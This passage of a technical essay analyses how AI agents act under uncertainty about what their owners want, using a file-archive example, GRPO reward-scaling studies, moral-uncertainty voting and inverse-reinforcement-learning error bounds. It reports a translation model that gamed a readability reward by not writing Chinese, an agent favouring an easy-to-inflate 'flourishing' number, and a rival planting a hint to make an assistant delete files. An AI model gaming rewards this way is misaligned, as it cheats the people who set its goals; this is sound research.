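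A short calculation supports this and shows how much consideration a larger weight buys. Scale every candidate to run from 0 to 1, and let w be the weight of the true reward. The agent could choose the outcome that is best under the true reward, which has an expected value of at least w. An outcome that scores u under the true reward has an expected value of at most wu + (1 − w), so the agent will choose it only if

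wu + (1 − w) ≥ w, or u ≥ (2w − 1)/w

With a weight of 0.75, the true reward receives at least two-thirds of its maximum, and with 0.6 at least a third. At 0.5 or below, the guarantee is zero. For example, a true reward with a weight of 0.4 can receive none of its maximum if the same outcome is best under all the other candidates but has zero value under the true reward.

Demski's example in the comments is an AI that assigns equal probability to two goals, making paperclips and making staples. It could make hybrid objects that count as both, but these would probably be larger. If each hybrid takes more than twice the material of a single-purpose object, the AI gets more expected value from filling the universe with only paperclips or only staples.

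Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold holds only if the true reward is roughly linear in resources. If the true reward collapses when some key ingredient runs out, the agent has a strong reason to preserve that ingredient, even if it gives that reward only a modest weight. Demski agreed that further assumptions could help, and suggested another. Candidates that all fit the same human feedback should agree to some extent, which makes it harder to sacrifice one of them completely. He doubted that this was enough, because a powerful optimiser searches far from the situations the feedback covered, where the candidates may disagree widely.

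Demski also mentions maximising a weighted product of the rewards, with each weight as an exponent. A product is zero if any factor is zero, so this rule never abandons a candidate entirely. It is equivalent to maximising the weighted sum of the logarithms, as in the example with 1,000 files, but here it imposes diminishing returns whether or not the owner's preferences have them. If every file has the same value and p = 0.7, the rule deletes 70% of the files, for an expected value of 1.6 on the original scale, compared with 4 for deleting them all.

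Later work narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2021) sorts the things people might value into types, including goods that can be traded off against each other and necessities without which everything else is worthless. If three of ten possible necessities are real and the agent does not know which, letting any one of them fail reduces expected value by 30%. An agent that knows this will protect them all unless the gain from neglecting one is large. Getting the numbers slightly wrong does little harm, but omitting a variable or giving it the wrong type brings the original problem back. The *AISC team report* (2023), from a research camp on AI safety, supports Demski's position on practical grounds, because good priors are hard to specify and the actions that look best usually lie where designers have the least data. Armstrong's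 case for averaging is therefore sound if the agent has a good belief, but Demski questions whether it will.

### How the scale of a reward acts like belief

Candidate goals may also be unequal because their scores use different scales. In the archive without storage, multiplying the scores under H2 by ten moved the decision boundary from p = 0.5 to p = 0.91. Doubling them instead moves it to p = 2/3, where Delete (worth 30p − 20) and Keep (worth 20 − 30p) are equal.

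Doubling the scores under H2 has the same effect on the policy as replacing p with

q = p / (p + 2(1 − p))

A belief of 0.6 then has the same effect as a belief of 0.43. The formula also works with more than two policies. If storage is available and its score under H2 doubles as well, the assistant stores the files for beliefs between 0.57 and 0.75, instead of between 0.4 and 0.6. Rescaling moves the boundaries without changing the order of the policies, so it cannot turn a flat frontier into a bulging one.

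The new boundary is correct if the files would matter twice as much to an owner who wants them. But if the doubling comes from an arbitrary choice of units, the assistant acts as though the owner were more likely to want the files than it actually believes. A reward with a probability of 1% and scores a hundred times too large has as much influence as a correctly scaled reward that is certain. *Accounting for Context* (2026) calls outcomes "fanatical" when a theory with little support has an outsized effect like this.

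Armstrong raises the related worry that an agent will favour rewards that are easy to optimise. If the true goal is for people to flourish and a rival goal is merely to increase a number labelled "flourishing", the agent can score far higher on the rival and will put its effort there. With many candidates, some are bound to be easy. His remedy is to *normalise* the rewards, for instance by making each one run from 0 to 1, though he adds that every standard method introduces distortions. For example, normalising removes real differences in stakes. When a wrongful deletion carries a penalty of 100, the assistant should delete only above p = 0.85. Rescaling the reward under each hypothesis to run from 0 to 1 moves that threshold back to 0.5.

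Language models trained on several rewards show both problems. Many developers train them with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when GRPO adds up several rewards, those that vary most have the most influence. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are 0.20 and 0.98.

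Researchers trained a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The model learned to raise its readability score by not writing Chinese, and the share of non-Chinese outputs rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after. When the researchers divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, the share fell to 5.6%. A heavy penalty for non-Chinese text reduced it to 1.2% under ordinary GRPO, so fixing the faulty reward worked as well as fixing the scale.

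Changing the relative weights of two rewards may have little effect when one is much easier to achieve than the other. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers and for staying under a length limit. Halving the weight on length changed the share of over-long answers to AIME competition problems by less than one percentage point. The share clearly rose only when they cut the weight to a quarter. An optimal policy could also stay the same across a range of weights and then change. But the model learned the easier length reward first, which in a smaller model reached its maximum within about 100 steps, so these runs do not show at which weights the optimal policy would change.

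The researchers then changed the reward so that an answer earned the length bonus only if it was correct. Under ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, while the share of over-long answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. With the new reward, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of over-long answers.

### Trolley problems in a gridworld

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tested compromise directly, using ethical theories in place of candidate rewards. The agent's *credence* in a theory is the probability it assigns to that theory being correct. In their double trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for X people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch to send the trolley towards two other people, or push a large man onto the track to stop it. Under the utilitarian theory, everyone harmed counts. Under the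 deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, only harm the agent causes counts, and pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Flip the switch | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

When X = 10 and the agent's credence in utilitarianism is c, a plain credence-weighted sum gives pushing a value of 3c − 4, switching −1 − c and doing nothing −10c. Switching beats doing nothing when c is above 1/9, and it beats pushing when c is below 3/4. Switching is therefore the best option over nearly two-thirds of the range of credences, although it is a compromise that neither theory ranks first. Without the option of switching, the agent would go straight from doing nothing to pushing the man at c = 4/13, or about 0.31.

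This sum treats one unit of utilitarian harm as equal to one unit of deontological wrong, and Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that any fact justifies that. In the simpler trolley problem, the agent can only switch the trolley towards one person or let it hit X people. If switching costs −1 under deontology and X = 10, an agent that maximizes the weighted sum switches when c is above 0.10. If the same deontological preference is written as −10, the agent switches only when c is above 0.53. They therefore looked for rules that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its units.

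One such rule, *Nash voting*, gives each theory an equal budget of votes and trains a separate neural network to cast them. The agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted total. Apart from minor artefacts, this system never compromised by flipping the switch in the double trolley problem. Each network put all its votes on the action its theory ranked highest, so the agent took the action favoured by the theory with more credence, however small the difference. Its policy therefore changed as abruptly with credence as that of an agent that acts on the most probable reward. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained each network without telling it which theory it was competing against, the agent sometimes compromised, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the cause.

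Their alternative, *variance voting*, computes the votes directly from the theories' scores. For each theory i, let Q_i(s, a) be the expected total score of action a in state s, μ_i(s) its average over the available actions, and σ_i its typical spread across actions and states. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

Σ_i C_i (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i

where C_i is the credence in theory i. This is a weighted sum with each theory divided by its own spread, so multiplying a theory's scores by ten changes nothing. In the experiments, the agent flipped the switch when the two credences were fairly similar, and did so over a wider range as X increased. The evidence is qualitative. Ecoffet and Lehman used a single training run for each variant and, where training was unstable, selected the plot that seemed to them most representative.

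Dividing by the spread also has a drawback, because the spread depends on which actions are available. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the simpler trolley problem, worth −300 to utilitarianism and −10 to deontology. The agent never chose it, yet in many cases its presence changed the decision from switching to doing nothing, because it increased the utilitarian spread more than the deontological one. If the task is reduced to a single choice, with X varying evenly between 1 and 10 as it did in training, doomsday multiplies the utilitarian spread by about 54 and the deontological spread by about 9, so utilitarianism loses five-sixths of its relative influence. At X = 10, the utilitarian credence needed for the agent to switch rises from 0.37 to 0.78. The extra action did not affect Nash voting.

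Designers can avoid the need for a common scale by ranking the theories. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a higher-ranked theory's verdict takes priority over a lower-ranked theory's. A small change in credence then has no effect unless it changes the ranking, but the agent also won't compromise a higher-ranked theory's verdict for a lower-ranked theory, however much is at stake according to the lower-ranked one.

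Variance voting can make the policy flip even when no belief changes. The spread σ_i depends on the states the agent visits, which depend on its policy. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a symmetrical task with two theories at a credence of 0.5 each. Whichever of the two actions the agent takes, the resulting spreads favour the other, so a deterministic agent trained this way switches back and forth forever.

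## What does it cost to be on the wrong side of the flip?

An agent loses almost nothing when its policy flips, because the two policies have equal value at the boundary. A small error in belief can put the agent on the wrong side only where the two policies are nearly equal in value. The argument that flips are harmless relies on this fact, and a short proof uses it to bound the loss.

### The loss bound

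Suppose the evidence supports a belief p, but the agent acts on a different belief q. Write V(π, p) for the expected value of policy π under p. Let B be the gap between the highest and lowest value that a policy can have under any candidate reward. Let TV be the total variation distance between p and q, here the amount of probability that must move between candidates to turn one belief into the other. Each unit of probability moved changes a policy's expected value by at most B, so

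|V(π, p) − V(π, q)| ≤ TV × B

Now let π_p be the best policy under p and π_q the best under q. The agent chooses π_q, and its loss is the amount by which π_q falls short of π_p when p is correct:

V(π_p, p) − V(π_q, p) = [V(π_p, p) − V(π_p, q)] + [V(π_p, q) − V(π_q, q)] + [V(π_q, q) − V(π_q, p)]

The first and last brackets each compare one policy under two beliefs, so neither exceeds TV × B. The middle bracket is zero or negative, because π_q is the best policy under q. Therefore

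loss ≤ 2 × TV × B

In the archive, B is 20. If the correct belief is 0.49 but the assistant acts on 0.51, TV is 0.02 and the loss is at most 0.8. The actual loss is 0.4, the margin at p = 0.49. The bound is exact when the agent's belief lies on the boundary. For example, an assistant that believes 0.5 and breaks the tie in favour of Delete loses 0.8 if the correct belief is 0.48.

Larger errors in belief can lead to larger losses, but only if they cross a boundary. An assistant that acts on a belief of 0.51 when 0.3 is correct loses 8, while one that acts on 0.9 when 0.6 is correct loses nothing, because it would choose Delete at either belief.

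The proof works for any number of policies and candidates. It also covers plans that respond to later evidence, because each plan still has a fixed value under each candidate. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*, proved a version for controllers that start with a wrong prior over a system's state and observe that state imperfectly. A fixed but unknown reward function can count as part of the hidden state, so their result extends to reward-learning agents. Their looser constant gives a limit of 1.6, compared with 0.8 from the proof above.

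### Ignorance costs more than the flip

The loss from the flip is small beside the loss from not knowing what the owner wants. Suppose again that 0.49 is the correct belief:

| Assistant | What it does | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the owner's wish | Deletes under H1, keeps under H2 | 10 |
| Acts on 0.49 | Keeps | 0.2 |
| Acts on 0.51 | Deletes | −0.2 |

The assistant that acts on a belief of 0.51 scores 10.2 less on average than one that knows the truth. Of that gap, 9.8 comes from not knowing the truth and 0.4 from the error in its belief. A wrong deletion scores −10 when keeping the files would have scored +10, so the owner loses 20. An assistant with exactly the right belief loses just as much with each mistake, and it still chooses wrongly 49% of the time. The flip raises that chance to 51%. Most of the expected loss near a boundary therefore comes from not knowing the truth,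 and an agent with exactly the right probabilities would still face it.

Decision analysts call the 9.8 the *expected value of perfect information*. It is also the most payoff an agent should give up to learn the truth for certain. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that it equals the probability that learning the truth would change the decision, multiplied by the average gain when it does. At p = 0.49, the truth would change Keep to Delete with probability 0.49, for a gain of 20, and 0.49 × 20 is 9.8. They recommend this figure as a measure of how sensitive a decision is. Other measures, they had argued in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Felli and Hazen, 1998), reflect only how likely the decision is to change, not how much the change is worth.

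Felli and Hazen's example is a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best option, surgery followed by radiation, gave 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had varied the inputs to see when another treatment would become the best choice, and judged the choice sensitive to five of them, including the risk of dying in surgery. Felli and Hazen gave each input a probability distribution based on the ranges in that analysis. Learning the exact value of any one of the five would have added less than 1.2% to the 108 weeks. The most valuable single input was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which was not among the five. Learning all the inputs at once would have added about six weeks. An estimate can therefore be close to the point where the best choice changes, even though being on the wrong side of that point would make little difference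 to the outcome.

### The nearest belief at which switching pays

The same distinction separates two ways of measuring how close a belief is to causing a problem. Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968), in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*, looked for the smallest change in a decision maker's probabilities that would make a different option best. For an assistant at p = 0.49, that change is 0.01.

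Pierce and Folks (1969), in *Sensitivity of Bayes Procedures to the Prior Distribution*, looked for the nearest belief at which the best decision would improve on the current one by a fixed amount ε. At any nearer belief, the current decision is within ε of the best. In the archive example, switching from Keep to Delete gains 40p − 20, which reaches ε at p = 0.5 + ε/40. If the owner does not mind losing up to 4 points in expectation, the nearest belief that matters is 0.6. An assistant at 0.49 is then 0.11 away from that belief, rather than 0.01 away from the flip at 0.5.

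Choosing ε means judging what the owner would notice, which can't be calculated from the agent's beliefs. When ε = 0, the two measures are the same.

### Stable decision problems

Kadane and Chuang (1976), in *Stable Decision Problems*, asked when small errors in belief are harmless in general. They argued that people who state their beliefs and losses mean them only approximately, and hope that the approximation does not lead to much worse decisions. Their definition makes that hope exact. Let L(θ, D) be the loss from decision D when the unknown quantity is θ, and let H be a belief about θ. Take a sequence of correct beliefs F_n and a sequence of beliefs G_n on which the agent acts, both converging to H. At each step the agent picks a decision D_n(ε) whose expected loss under G_n is within ε of the lowest possible. The problem is *strongly stable* if, for all such sequences and decisions,

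lim_{ε→0} lim sup_{n→∞} [ E_{F_n} L(θ, D_n(ε)) − inf_D E_{F_n} L(θ, D) ] = 0

The bracket is the extra loss from acting on G_n when F_n is correct. If it vanishes only for a particular choice of decisions, the problem is *weakly stable*, and otherwise it is unstable. (Kadane and Chuang also allowed small errors in the loss function and proved that these make no difference to which problems are stable.)

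Their example of an unstable problem is a common one. An agent must guess a number θ that could be any real number, and its loss is the squared error (θ − D)², where D is its guess. The best guess is the mean of its belief. Suppose the mean is 0, but the correct belief also gives a probability of 1/n to the value n. The correct mean is then 1, and the expected loss from guessing 0 is 1 higher than from the best guess. The difference in loss is still 1 at n = 1,000,000, when the two beliefs differ by at most one part in a million. Stanca (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Choice*, changes the example by putting the 1/n probability on n² instead of n. The best guess then moves by about n, so the extra loss grows without limit as the error in belief shrinks.

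The loss bound gives no guarantee here because B is infinite. If θ must lie in a bounded interval, the problem becomes strongly stable. Kadane and Chuang proved the same for every bounded loss function that is continuous in θ, provided the continuity is uniform across decisions. The loss doesn't have to be bounded, though, since guessing with absolute error |θ − D| is also stable on the whole line as long as the expected loss is finite.

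By this standard the archive decision is strongly stable even at p = 0.5, where the policy flips, because stability concerns what the agent loses and allows its decision to jump. Stanca's results for changes in belief resemble Xu's for changes in reward. The best achievable value changes continuously with belief when the set of options is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), but a stable choice is guaranteed only when the best option is unique. In smooth problems the decision itself can change gradually. Kadane and Srinivasan (1996) showed in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability* that for certain smooth, strictly convex losses, stability makes the best decision a differentiable function of the prior.

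A choice between two actions can still be unstable if the loss jumps at some value of θ. Suppose the owner wants files removed after θ years, and a file is exactly ten years old. Deleting it scores +10 if θ is at most 10 and −10 otherwise, and keeping it scores the reverse. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.3 to five years, 0.4 to exactly ten and 0.3 to twenty. Deletion is right with probability 0.7, so the assistant deletes the file, expecting to score 4. If the middle value should have been ten years and one day, deletion is right with probability only 0.3, and its expected score is −4, which is 8 less than for keeping the file.

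This error is small under Kadane and Chuang's definition, because 40% of the probability has moved by only a day, but large under total variation, because that 40% now supports a different hypothesis. The loss bound rises to 16. The bound holds, but it would not reassure an engineer who considers a one-day error negligible. If the probabilities of five, ten and twenty years were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, deletion and keeping would tie. Keeping would then be what Kadane and Chuang call the stabilising decision, because moving the middle value by a day can only make keeping better.

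### Very large stakes

The loss bound fails when scores are unbounded, and it is large when scores are finite but large. Suppose a wrongful deletion is worth −1,000,000 instead of −10. The boundary moves to about p = 0.99998. An assistant that treats H1 as certain when its probability is 0.99 deletes the files and loses about 9,980 in expectation, although its belief is wrong by only 0.01. The loss is so large because the 0.01 probability it ignores accounts for nearly all of the expected value.

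Designers can keep B finite by capping the reward, as many reward-learning methods do by fixing the lowest and highest scores in advance. The bound then limits the loss on the capped scale. If the owner's real losses exceed the cap, they also exceed the bound.

### Long horizons

For an agent that plans ahead, the bound on the loss still holds over a long horizon, but it is larger. Kara and Yüksel proved that with a discount factor γ, the bound is 1/(1 − γ) times the bound for one step, the same multiplier that links errors in reward to errors in action values. Without discounting, the bound on the total loss grows in proportion to the number of steps H, while the bound per step stays the same.

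Agents that do not plan over the whole horizon can do worse. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior at each step and takes the best action for that hypothesis. They compared an agent that has the right prior with one that has a wrong prior, and proved that their total rewards differ by at most

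2 × H² × TV × B

where B is now the range for a single step. The square arises in stages. At each step, the error in the posterior is on average at most twice the error in the prior, so the two agents choose differently with probability at most 2 × TV. Over H steps, the chance that their histories have diverged is at most 2 × H × TV. Once they have, the difference can be as much as B at every step, or H × B in total. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed priors for which the loss does grow with the square of the horizon, so no better general bound is possible except for a constant factor. With ten steps, B = 20 and an error of 0.02, the limit is 80 for Thompson sampling and 8 for an agent that plans optimally.

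The theorem requires the agent's choice probabilities to change gradually with its belief. The archive assistant does not meet this condition, because its probability of deleting jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. If such an agent is also short-sighted, the loss bound does not hold.

Suppose the assistant handles 100 files one at a time, each with the usual scores, and maximises only its expected score on the current file. The owner reacts only when it deletes a file, and the reaction reveals whether H1 or H2 is true. If the assistant's belief is 0.51, it deletes the first file, learns the truth, and makes the right choice for the other 99, for an expected total of 0.2 + 990 = 990.2. If its belief is 0.49 when 0.51 is correct, it keeps the first file, learns nothing, and keeps the rest too, for an expected total of −20. The 0.02 error in belief lowers the expected total by about 1,010 points,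 while the bound for a planning agent is 80.

The proof fails at the middle bracket because keeping every file is not the best plan, even for an agent whose belief is 0.49. A planner with that belief would delete the first file to find out what the owner wants, and would lose nothing from its error. As Simchowitz and colleagues note, a long horizon usually helps an agent recover from a bad prior, provided the prior gives the truth some probability. The short-sighted assistant never recovers because the flip also determined whether it would receive any evidence.

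### Irreversible acts, many copies and repeated reversals

The bound still holds for an irreversible act if the agent's scores include the value of being able to change course. Suppose the owner returns tomorrow and will say what to do, and a day's delay lowers the score by one point. Keeping the files for now is then worth 9 under either hypothesis, while deleting them at p = 0.51 is worth only 0.2, so the two options are far from tied. An assistant that scores Keep as though it were final gives Keep −0.2 and Delete 0.2, so it deletes the files and loses 8.8 points of expected value. The bound doesn't limit this loss because it covers only mistakes in belief, and this mistake is in the scores.

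The bound grows in proportion to the number of copies of the agent. Suppose 1,000 assistants serve 1,000 owners, and all act on a belief of 0.51 when 0.49 is correct. If the owners' wishes are independent, the flip raises the expected number of wrong decisions from 490 to 510, for an expected total loss of 400 points. If a single fact determines what all the owners want, the expected loss is still 400 points, but either all 1,000 assistants make a wrong deletion or none do. Expected value doesn't capture that difference, which would matter to a regulator or an insurer.

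The bound fails when the harms caused by copies of the assistant do not simply add up. If the 1,000 archives hold duplicates of the same records, deleting the first archive harms nobody, but deleting the last destroys the records entirely. An assistant that considers only its own archive leaves this harm out of B. For the bound to hold for the group, B must cover the combined effect of what all the copies do.

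The bound limits the loss from a single choice, so it doesn't cover repeated reversals either. Suppose the assistant wastes one point of work each time it changes plan, and its belief crosses 0.5 a hundred times. If it ignores that waste when choosing, it loses 100 points pursuing gains of a fraction of a point. In the worst case, it finishes neither plan. If Armstrong's left-or-right robot were in a long corridor instead of on a few squares, it could turn round each time its belief crossed 0.5 and never reach either end.

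An agent that accounts for the cost of switching avoids most of this. With a switching cost of one point, it would change a final, one-off plan only when the margin exceeded one point, at beliefs below 0.475 or above 0.525. Doob's upcrossing inequality also limits how much a consistent Bayesian should expect to waver. If its belief starts at 0.5 and changes only in response to evidence, it should expect that belief to rise from 0.49 to 0.51 no more than about 12 times, however long it runs. An agent that wavers far more than this probably has a faulty model of its evidence, or its developers keep retraining it.

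### Errors that depend on the truth

Near a boundary, a very small push is enough to change the policy, so an outsider may be able to flip it with little effort. If the outsider knows no more than the assistant does, the owner's expected loss from a push of 0.02 is still at most 0.8. The owner's scores don't include the outsider's gains or third parties' losses, so both may be far larger than that.

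A rival who knows what the owner wants can do much more damage. Suppose the ordinary evidence justifies a belief of 0.49 that the owner wants the files deleted. When the owner wants them kept, the rival plants a misleading hint that raises the assistant's belief to 0.51, and the assistant deletes them. When the owner wants them deleted, the rival does nothing and the assistant keeps them. The assistant is now wrong every time, so its expected score falls from 0.2 to −10, even though the hint shifts its belief by only 0.02.

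The proof assumes that p is the correct belief given everything that has happened, including the hint. Since the rival plants the hint only under H2, the correct belief once it appears is p = 0. The assistant's belief of 0.51 is then wrong by 0.51, and the bound of 20.4 covers the 20 points the owner loses. However, the size of the push does not indicate the size of the error. An accidental fault can do the same harm if it is more common under one of the hypotheses.

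### Beliefs that are badly wrong

The bound is useful only if TV is small, and an agent cannot check this from its own belief. Surprising evidence can greatly magnify a tiny error in the prior. If the agent gives H1 a probability of 0.002 when 0.001 is correct, and then sees evidence a thousand times likelier under H1 than under H2, its posterior for H1 is 0.67 instead of 0.5. Simchowitz and colleagues' result on average posterior error implies that such cases are rare when the prior is nearly right, but it gives no protection when one occurs.

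The error can also be large from the start if none of the agent's hypotheses is true. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) illustrates this with a model that allows only the values 0.2 and 0.8 for an unknown quantity whose true value is neither. Even when both are equally far from the truth, a Bayesian can become strongly convinced of one.

In the archive example, suppose an owner who fits H1 deletes each old file with probability 0.8, and one who fits H2 does so with probability 0.2. The real owner decides case by case and deletes half of them on average, in no pattern the assistant can detect. Each deletion multiplies the odds on H1 by four, and each file kept divides them by four. After 100 files, the numbers deleted and kept differ by at least four about three times in four. The odds are then 256 to 1 or more in favour of one hypothesis, and chance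 alone determines which.

Biologists have met this problem when using DNA to work out how species are related. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) shows that when the competing models are all wrong, and nearly equally so, Bayesian model selection tends to support one with high confidence. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) finds similar overconfidence in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where the probabilities concentrated on one model although other measures of fit differed little between models.

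Once TV exceeds one half, the bound is larger than B, so it guarantees nothing. For example, two assistants could watch the same owner handle different batches of files, and one could become almost certain that the owner wants old files gone while the other becomes almost certain that the owner wants them kept. Both would have a margin of nearly 20, so neither would appear to be near a boundary.

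## How easily do learned rewards, and the policies trained on them, actually shift?

An agent's belief about what someone wants depends on its assumptions about how that person behaves. A small error in some of these assumptions can completely change the inferred reward, while an error in others makes no difference. Theorems now cover much of how these errors affect the inferred reward, but there is less evidence on how a changed reward affects the policy. In small simulated worlds, most errors don't affect the policy's performance, but a few greatly reduce it. The most direct experiments on language models don't report the numbers needed to determine how sensitive the models are.

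### Small errors in the model of the person

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) compared how a person actually behaves with how the learner assumes someone with the same reward would behave. They measured the gap by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Their learner keeps only the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable.

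For any task with continuous actions and any record of behaviour, a person's policy can diverge arbitrarily little from the one the learner assumes and still give the learner a squared error more than half the worst possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions on record. In one example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the unknown reward parameter also lies between 0 and 1. People whose parameter is below 0.001 behave as the learner assumes, except that they are about a billion times more likely to pick a number in a narrow window around one value. If the window is 10⁻¹² wide, it holds only about a thousandth of the probability, so their behaviour looks almost normal. But once the learner sees a number from that window, the best explanation is a parameter below 0.001, and a learner that doesn't know about the window will choose a different one.

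Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, and they proved a reassuring bound for more ordinary ones. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, an action that loses favour as a parameter rises must never regain it. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where c measures how strong the concavity is. Since the left side is a squared error, cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the guaranteed error.

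They also bounded the divergence for particular human biases. If the person discounts the future more heavily than the learner assumes, the divergence is at most proportional to the difference between the two discount factors, but the constant can be very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is about 9. A divergence that large could mean that the person always takes an action that the learner gives a probability of one in 9,000. The bound therefore shows that the error vanishes as the discount factors converge, but does little to limit its size at realistic values.

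Their experiments were more encouraging than that number. In every test, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the learner's model of the demonstrator approached the demonstrator's real behaviour, and no small error in the model produced a large error in the reward. In three gridworlds, a simulated demonstrator could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal whose larger reward the learner had to infer. The demonstrator either underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction or discounted the future too heavily. In Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft game, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. Ten people also played the game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash early.

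These tests measured errors in the reward but did not train new policies on it. In the gridworlds, the best policy switches from the waypoint to the goal at some value of the goal's reward. Near that value, even a small error in the reward could send an agent to the wrong place.

### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors are harmless. Their learner has unlimited data, and so has the person's exact policy, but it may use a wrong model of how the person's reward produces that policy.

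The softmax model assumes that people choose better actions more often. A learner that uses it can have the exact probabilities wrong and still infer a reward with the right optimal policies, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the learner also has to rank all the other policies correctly, it can be wrong only about α, which measures the person's skill. If the learner instead assumes that people always act optimally, no error in its model is safe.

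An agent with little data can't rely on the result about α. In the archive, one deletion by the owner raised p to 0.73 with α = 0.5 and to 0.88 with α = 1. If a wrongful deletion is worth −100, the assistant deletes the files only when p is above about 0.85, so its decision depends on which α it assumes. More data would eventually settle the question, but the assistant may have to act before then.

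Errors about the discount factor or about how actions lead to new states are more serious. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that a learner must get both exactly right to be sure of finding the right optimal policies. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proves that nearly correct values don't in general give similar policies, as they had earlier presumed they would. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the learned reward function can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, however close the two discount factors are. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities.

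The reason is that behaviour leaves part of the reward undetermined. Attach any number Φ(s) to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The additions cancel out over time, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and an agent with discount factor γ behaves as before. A learner that assumes γ₁ can therefore add such a term without fitting the record any worse. But if the person's discount factor is γ₂, the term splits into two parts:

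γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is harmless for the person, but the last term rewards reaching states with a high Φ. If γ₁ − γ₂ = 0.001 and Φ = 10,000, this bonus is 10 per visit, which could outweigh everything the person cares about.

A prior that limits the size of rewards also limits this distortion. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the added term can't exceed 2 in size, so Φ can't exceed 2/(1 − γ₁), which is 20 when γ₁ = 0.9. The unwanted bonus is then at most 0.02 per step, which could still change a decision between actions of nearly equal value but would rarely change other decisions. Skalse and Abate likewise suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still among them.

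They also proved that, for any continuous model of behaviour, a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward when the person is almost indifferent. Suppose the right choice for a file is worth +0.01 to the owner and the wrong one −0.01. With α = 0.5, an owner who wants old files gone deletes 50.25% of them, and one who wants them kept deletes 49.75%. The assistant would need to watch the owner handle tens of thousands of files to tell the two apart. Such an owner would lose little from a mistake, but the distance doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, so the two owners still count as complete opposites. The assistant also can't be sure the stakes are small, because an owner with stakes of ±10 who chooses almost at random (α = 0.0005) would delete the same share of files.

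This analysis and the bound that Hong and colleagues proved for wrong discount factors apply to different problems, so they don't conflict. Hong and colleagues assume strong concavity, which means that only one reward fits the data best. This rules out any change to the reward that leaves behaviour unchanged, such as adding a Φ term. In their experiments the only unknown was a single number, either the goal's reward or the pad's position. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many rewards explain the data equally well. The dispute is therefore over how much designers can assume about the reward in advance. A robot that needs to learn only one number can tolerate a slightly wrong model of the person, but this isn't guaranteed for a system that must learn a reward for every situation.

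### Misjudging which options the person had

A learner can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packets and high prices.

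The archive assistant can make the same mistake. Suppose it starts at p = 0.6 and sees the owner keep a file that the owner had no permission to delete. The owner had no choice, so p should stay at 0.6 and the assistant should delete the old files. If the assistant assumes that the owner could have deleted the file, then with α = 0.5, p falls to 0.36 and the assistant keeps the old files.

Freedman and colleagues tested this in four simulated gridworlds containing lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from their options. The robot updated a uniform prior twice, once using the person's real options and once using a mistaken list of them, then computed the optimal policy for the mean reward from each update. The researchers scored both policies by the true reward. Regret is how much worse the policy from the mistaken list scored, so it is negative when the mistake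 helped. Each kind of mistake had 24 cases.

| Who had the best option? | The robot's list, compared with the real one | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and robot | Too short | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Person and robot | Too long | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Person and robot | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Robot's list only | Too long | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Robot's list only | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 | 6.38 |

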